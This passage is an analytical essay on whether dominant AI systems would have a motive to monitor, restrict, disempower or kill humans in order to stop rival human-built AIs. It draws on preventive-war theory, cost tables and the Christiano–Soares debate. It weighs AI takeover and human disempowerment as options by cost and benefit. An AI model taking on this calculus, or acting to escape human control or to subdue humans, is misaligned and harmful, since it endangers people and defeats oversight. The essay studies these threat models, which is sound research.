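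In other ways the episode favours the incumbents. The discoveries came from two of the leading AI developers rather than a weaker rival. They came at around the same time, as with the 3-SAT algorithm, so a newcomer's head start might have been short. Incumbents could also avoid relying on some of these assumptions. A one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key of the same length, is provably unbreakable if the key stays secret and is never reused. Delivering such keys is too inconvenient for most people, but a system with its own robots could do it for its most important messages.

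Replacing a weakened defence takes time. On December 2, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and seven other large companies supported the government's call for everyone to move to the new standards as soon as possible. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. An attacker that already knew the weaknesses would have until then to use them.

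How many months a newcomer is behind matters even if it never catches up. Once the leaders can find a certain kind of flaw, they have until the newcomer reaches the same level to repair it. If the newcomer is six months behind and the repairs take two years, the defences are exposed for eighteen months, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

Computer security already works like this. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the security specialist Alex Stamos estimated in April 2026 that open-weight models would take about six months to match the leading ones at finding bugs. He expected criminals to then use them for extortion. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in an August letter that hospitals, water plants and other services had only months to prepare for such attacks.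 According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), the companies also wrote that AI is helping defenders fix weaknesses that have built up over years.

A better AI model elsewhere doesn't make a hospital with outdated software any safer unless somebody uses that model to protect it. Incumbents would have the same problem with any old or human-run systems they still needed. They could repair their own machines much faster than people can, but a newcomer would look for whatever they hadn't fixed yet.

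### A small newcomer between two large rivals

If the incumbents are divided, a newcomer might matter even if it couldn't hurt any of them by itself. Suppose three voters have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a decision needs 51. Any two voters can win together, but none can win alone. The voter with 2 votes can therefore turn a losing side into a winning one as often as either of the others, so by this measure all three have equal power.

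The result depends on the exact numbers.

| Votes (51 needed) | Share of voting power, in the same order |
|---|---|
| 49, 49, 2 | one third each |
| 52, 46, 2 | all, none, none |
| 40, 30, 28, 2 | one third, one third, one third, none |

If a newcomer has 2 and two incumbents share the other 98, the newcomer is decisive only when neither incumbent has a majority. If every division of the 98 were equally likely, that would happen about 2% of the time. Rivals that watched each other closely might deliberately stay near equality, which would make such a split more common. A third large incumbent could remove all of the newcomer's influence, as the last row shows.

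Real power also differs from votes because 51 doesn't reliably beat 49. If each side's chance of winning a conflict is proportional to its resources, two incumbents with 49 each have even chances, and an alliance with the newcomer raises one side's chance to just 51%. The voting example fits better when small advantages decide the outcome. If chances were proportional to the tenth power of resources, the alliance would win 60% of the time, and with the hundredth power it would win 98%. Nobody knows which exponent would describe a conflict between superintelligent systems.

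The two large voters can also combine their 98 votes, and the third would then hardly matter. Similarly, incumbents that feared a newcomer's influence could agree to stop it together, without either giving up much. To gain influence by siding with one incumbent, the newcomer would have to survive long enough to be worth recruiting, and its ally would have to keep its promises afterwards.

A newcomer with almost no resources could still be a valuable ally if it knew of a weakness in an incumbent. Most of the effort in the Go attacks went into finding the weakness. A newcomer that found one in an incumbent might lack the means to exploit it fully, but a rival incumbent would have them. Two incumbents could protect themselves by promising to tell each other about any weakness a newcomer offered to sell, though each would be tempted to keep quiet about one that affected only the other.

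## Does the threat give AI systems a motive to restrict humans?

A newcomer that found a single weakness, or sold one to a rival incumbent, could do harm out of proportion to its size. The chance may be small, and some small dangers aren't worth the trouble of preventing. Whether incumbents would have a motive to restrict humans therefore depends on the price of restriction and on what else would keep them safe. Restriction pays when

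risk removed × loss > cost of restriction

and no cheaper measure protects the incumbents as well. The cost includes the effort of restricting people, the damage if they resist, any trade the incumbents give up, and harm to anything else they value.

Suppose a human project has a 2% chance of destroying half of the existing AI systems' property, and a ban on such projects would cut that chance to 0.5%. The 1.5-point reduction would save the systems an expected 0.75% of their property, so they should impose the ban if it costs them less than that. But if stronger defences would reduce the risk just as much for 0.1% of their property, they should build the defences instead of restricting humans.

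### What the commenters thought it would cost

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano said he thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. A trillionth of what humanity produces today is about $100 a year. He guessed that an AI would gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing everyone.

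Soares claimed that removing humans would be easier than monitoring them. Another commenter replied that several superintelligent AI police for every human would not use much energy compared with what human bodies use, and would use even less compared with a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Rough arithmetic supports the reply for an incumbent that has spread beyond Earth. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies use about 0.8 terawatts, or two quadrillionths of the sun's output. If an incumbent controlled the sun's energy, policing humans with ten times as much energy as their bodies use would take far less than a trillionth of its supply.

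On Christiano's figures, even a tiny threat from humans would give an incumbent AI a motive to do something about it. A one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything justifies using up to a billionth of its resources to remove the risk, and he thinks protection would take only a trillionth, a thousand times less. On the scale of today's world economy, the incumbent would pay $100 to avoid an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

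If a one-in-a-billion risk of losing everything remained after the incumbent had put this protection in place, removing humans could be worth up to another billionth of its resources. But Christiano wrote "much less" than one in a billion, and he was describing serious inconvenience, which may fall far short of losing everything. If that inconvenience would use up 1% of the incumbent's resources, then even at one-in-a-billion odds it should give up at most a hundred-billionth of them to remove the risk.

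When the remaining threat is this small, almost any other consideration could determine whether an AI restricts humans. Christiano points out that people spend more than a trillionth of their resources on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they don't believe in. If an AI cared about humans even that much, its concern could outweigh the threat. A slight dislike of humans could equally lead it to restrict them.

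Soares answers that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI that cared slightly might also fail to protect people if it compared absolute amounts of resources. A billionth of a civilisation that spans many galaxies is still an enormous amount of matter and energy, and the AI might value other uses for it more than it valued humans. Christiano's argument works best for an AI that would give up a small *share* of what it has, however much that is.

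### Defences, watching, bans and disempowerment

Incumbents could respond to the threat in several ways, with very different consequences for people. They could harden their own systems and let humans build what they like. They could monitor humans and step in only when a project became dangerous. They could impose a narrow limit, such as a ban on training powerful AI or on owning large numbers of chips, and leave the rest of human life alone. Or they could disempower people broadly by taking over their governments and industries, or by killing them.

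The invented figures below illustrate how an incumbent might choose. Each is a percentage of everything the incumbent has. The last column is the sum of what the incumbent gives up by choosing an option and its expected loss from a successful newcomer.

| Response | Cost | Remaining chance of losing everything | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hardening | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 3 | 5 |
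| Narrow limit on AI | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Broad disempowerment | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |

Disempowering everyone would remove 9.5 points of risk and lose 8 points in other ways, so it passes a simple test of benefit against harm. It is still a bad choice here, because a narrow limit removes nearly all the same risk. Going from that limit to disempowerment would remove only another half point of risk and lose another five points, however large the original threat was. Someone who shows that a new AI could endanger the existing ones has therefore shown that the existing ones have a motive to do something, but not that they have a motive to disempower everyone.

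Changing the costs can change the ranking. If disempowerment cost 3 points instead of 8, its total would be 3.5 and it would be the best choice. Soares in effect believes its cost is low and the cost of monitoring is high. A narrow limit also depends on monitoring, since the incumbents would have to find the people who broke it. If evasion were easy, the limit might leave 5 points of risk instead of 1, and disempowerment at a cost of 3 would then have a much lower total.

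States face a similar choice. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes how a state may compare the cost of deterring attacks with the expected cost of eliminating the threat. The state has to pay for deterrence every year, while a war might end the danger for good. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) includes this comparison in a model of preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger. If the war keeps the rival weak for *N* further periods and both sides are patient, the cost is in effect spread over *N* + 1 periods. For example, a war that costs 10% of one year's income and keeps the rival weak for nine more years needs to save only 1% of income a year to be worthwhile.

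Human extinction would have a permanent effect, which seems to favour it over protection that must continue indefinitely. But this advantage matters less if protection takes only a small share of the incumbents' resources. An incumbent that spends a trillionth of its income on police every year spends a trillionth of its total income, however long it continues.

### Why a weak rival can provoke an attack

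The theory of war explains why an incumbent might act against a human project that can't yet hurt it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 10, leaving 90 for the winner. If the stronger state has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 81 from fighting and the weaker one 9. A peaceful split of 85 to 15 would leave both better off.

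Fearon argued that states may go to war because they bluff about their strength or are unable to commit to a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both reasons to countries racing to build superintelligence, and puts more weight on the inability to commit.

In Powell's account, a weak state that expects to grow stronger has to offer its stronger rival enough to prevent an attack. It can offer everything it has now and promise more later. But once it has grown, it can get better terms by threatening to fight, so it will want to break the promise. The stronger state foresees this and may attack while it still has the advantage.

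The mathematics is short. Let *d* be the fraction of the disputed goods that a war destroys, and let Δ be the amount by which the weaker side's chance of winning is about to rise. If the stronger side cares enough about the future, it prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

An AI system has a motive to fight now if it would lose more by fighting later than the war would destroy. If war destroys 10% of the goods, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in the humans' chance of winning is enough to create that motive, and if war destroys 1%, a rise of just over one point is enough.

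The condition doesn't include the weaker side's present chance of winning, so a rival with almost no chance now can provoke an attack if it is likely to have a substantial chance later, while a stronger rival that isn't growing can be safe. The rival also doesn't have to be on course to overtake the other side. Levy writes that a limited shift in power can trigger preventive action, most often when it crosses an important military threshold such as acquiring nuclear weapons. For a new AI, a comparable threshold might be copying itself too widely for anyone to remove.

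Powell treats the losses from war as fixed, but a superintelligence would lose very little by destroying one small laboratory. If it lost a millionth of what it had in an attack, preventing a rise of about a millionth in the newcomer's chance of winning would justify the attack. Incumbents could therefore have good reason to stop almost every serious project early. This would give them a reason to attack humanity in general only if they couldn't tell which people were running the projects.

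Humans would find it even harder than states do to make binding commitments. A government might sincerely promise never to build a rival AI, but it couldn't bind its successors or stop every group of citizens from trying. Nobody could make promises on behalf of the new AI, because even its builders might not know its goals. Inspections would help more than promises, because an existing AI that could check every large computer wouldn't need to trust the owners.

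People might also give up their ability to build AI rather than fight to keep it. Powell describes another of Fearon's results, in which two states bargain over territory that gives its owner military strength. If strength changes smoothly with territory, one state can make a series of small demands, each set so that the other does no worse by conceding than by going to war. The two states never fight, however much territory changes hands, even though each concession weakens the state that makes it.

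Chips are like this territory because whoever holds them can use them to become stronger. Incumbents could buy up factories one year, require licences the next and collect old hardware after that. Humans might not find any single step worth resisting. Moving gradually would make a narrow limit easier to impose, but the incumbents could also take political power from humans this way.

### Uncertainty about hidden projects

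Powell's calculation assumes that both sides know what is coming. Debs and Monteiro let the weaker side decide in secret whether to arm. Its stronger rival may detect this and can attack before the weapons are ready. An attack is worth considering only if

δ[*w*<sub>T</sub>(1) − *w*<sub>T</sub>(0)] > 1 − *w*<sub>T</sub>(0) − *w*<sub>D</sub>(0)

Here *w*<sub>T</sub>(1) and *w*<sub>T</sub>(0) are the shares of the disputed goods that the weaker side could expect from a war with and without the new weapons, *w*<sub>D</sub>(0) is the stronger side's share without them, and δ is the weight both sides give to the next period. The left-hand side is the expected shift in power, and the right-hand side is the cost of war, meaning what it would destroy. If the shift is smaller than that cost, the stronger side lets the weaker side arm.

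If the shift is larger, the outcome depends on how likely the stronger side is to notice. Suppose that humans would give up 3% of what is at stake to pursue a secret AI project, that success would shift 30% to them, and that an attack would destroy 10%. The model then gives these results.

| Chance of detecting a project | Chance of an attack | Attacks when there was no project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 47% of attacks |
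| 80% | 79% | 18% of attacks |
| 90% or more | 0 | none |

With a 50% chance of detection, the humans start a secret project half the time. The incumbent AIs can't conclude from a lack of evidence that there is no project, so they attack 80% of the time when they have detected nothing. Nearly half of their attacks are mistakes, made when no project exists. Once the chance of detection reaches 90%, a secret project no longer benefits the humans, so they don't start one and the incumbents have no reason to attack.

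Better surveillance therefore protects the people under it, at least from a mistaken attack. It also weakens Soares's argument that monitoring humans would be more trouble than removing them, because incumbents that were good at monitoring would rarely need to do anything harsher. The danger is greatest if a powerful AI could run on a few ordinary graphics cards, since the incumbents would then face a serious threat with little chance of detecting it.

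The model treats the weaker side as a single decision-maker that gives up a project once it is no longer worthwhile. Humanity is billions of people, and some would try to build a rival AI out of conviction, whatever the odds. The incumbents would still find most of these projects, but the threat of an attack would not deter everyone from starting one.

Incumbents could also be unsure whether human goals conflict with theirs. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one is hostile. If the declining state contains its rival in a limited way, a hostile rival has less reason to fake cooperation, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows the two states' goals are incompatible. A narrow limit on AI could work similarly, because people who accepted inspections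 would give the incumbents some evidence that they weren't planning an attack. But the incumbents would learn little about the goals of an AI those people might build later.

### Could trade and legal rights change the calculation?

If the incumbents disempowered people, they would lose, among other things, whatever people could have sold them. Salib and Goldstein (2026) base a proposal on this in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems of about human level that pursue goals humans don't want. They argue that under today's law, humans and these systems would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer peace.

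For example, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and a war in which both attack is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If an AI expects humans not to attack, it does better by attacking, because 4 is more than 3. If it expects them to attack, it also does better by attacking, because 1 is more than 0. Humans reason the same way, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

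Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some basic legal rights that companies already have, namely the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. A right against cruel treatment, like the one many animals have, would do little to prevent conflict because it gives humans and AIs nothing to gain from each other. Property and contract rights would let them trade repeatedly, so either side would lose future gains if it attacked.

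If trade in the example raises the value of peace for each side from 3 to 5, a surprise attack is still worth 4. An AI that expects humans to keep the peace now does better by keeping it too, but one that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Trade has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so peace lasts only while each side trusts the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are "not a panacea" and also consider imposing legal duties on AIs.

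People might have something worth offering a superintelligence even if it were better than them at every task. Suppose an incumbent AI can use an hour of computing time either to produce 100 units of research or to maintain ten machines, and a person can maintain one machine in an hour. Hiring the person for an hour frees a tenth of an hour of computing time, which is enough to produce 10 units of research. The incumbent gains if the person charges less than those 10 units are worth.

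This reasoning fails once the incumbent can easily make more workers. If the land and energy that support one person could support a robot that maintains twenty machines an hour, the incumbent would do better to replace the person. Soares makes this objection in *But why would the AI kill us?*, arguing that a sufficiently capable AI would take people apart and make better trading partners from the atoms. Salib and Goldstein's case is therefore strongest early on, while AI systems still need human labour and can't replace it quickly.

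Trade also does little to stop a narrow limit. People barred from training powerful AI can still grow food, repair machines and sell their services, so the incumbents could ban human AI projects and keep almost all the benefits of trade. Trade can therefore protect people's lives and much of their freedom, but probably not their freedom to build AI. In the earlier table, suppose lost trade accounts for five of the eight points of loss from disempowerment. If there were no trade to lose, the total for disempowerment would fall to 3.5, and it would replace the narrow limit as the best choice.

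Trade with humans might increase the threat. Richer humans could afford more hardware, and a new AI could learn from the services that existing systems sold. Trade may also fail to keep the peace if one side expects it to end. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites earlier work which found that trade may support peace only when states don't fear that their partners will cut them off. People who expected robots to replace them within ten years would have a reason to build an AI of their own while they still had money and influence.

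Salib and Goldstein also assume that humans decide which rights AIs get. If AI incumbents were in charge, humans would instead depend on the incumbents' laws. Several rival incumbents might respect human property because the same rules protected them from one another, and because an incumbent that robbed humans might alarm the others. Neither reason would apply to a single incumbent with no rivals.

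### Early and late incumbents

During the transition, before AI systems fully dominate, the threat is large, but acting against it would be risky and difficult. Human laboratories may be only months behind and have plenty of chips. But the AI systems still need people to run power stations and chip factories, and a failed attack could unite humanity against them. AI police that together used as much energy as all human bodies do would take nearly a quarter of the electricity the world generates today, and police running on today's chips would need far more.

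Later, when the incumbents have a wide lead, their own robots and far more energy, human projects are less dangerous and people are easier to restrain. The incumbents may still have a motive to act, because the motive depends on the size of the threat relative to the drawbacks of acting. If every figure in the earlier table were a billion times smaller, the totals would still rank in the same order.

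But the incumbents' own preferences would matter far more. Suppose an incumbent would give up a millionth of its resources to leave people free, and that, apart from this preference, disempowering them would make it half a percentage point better off. During the transition, its reason to disempower people is 5,000 times as strong as its preference for leaving them free. If the half-point gain later shrinks a billionfold, the preference becomes 200,000 times as strong as the reason to disempower them, so goodwill too mild to help people during the transition could then protect them completely.

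This agrees with Christiano's view that weak AI systems are more likely than powerful ones to kill people for their own safety. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover was conflict among AI systems, in which each might grab resources from humans or develop recklessly to win. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%, but that figure covers every cause, and he gave no separate one for deaths caused by fear of a new human-built AI. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought it would be easier for one AI to gain a decisive advantage.

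An early incumbent could also wait until disempowering people would take fewer resources. If it would take 8% of the incumbent's resources this year and 3% next year, when the incumbent will have more robots, waiting saves 5%. The incumbent should therefore wait only if the chance that a newcomer defeats it in the meantime is below about 5%. This means the motive for harsh measures may peak partway through the transition, when incumbents no longer need human workers but human projects still have a real chance of success.

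Any restrictions the incumbents imposed at that point could last. Once they were secure, enforcing a ban on humans building AI would take them almost no effort. Even a one-in-a-billion risk from a new AI might be reason enough to keep the ban, unless they cared about human freedom for its own sake.
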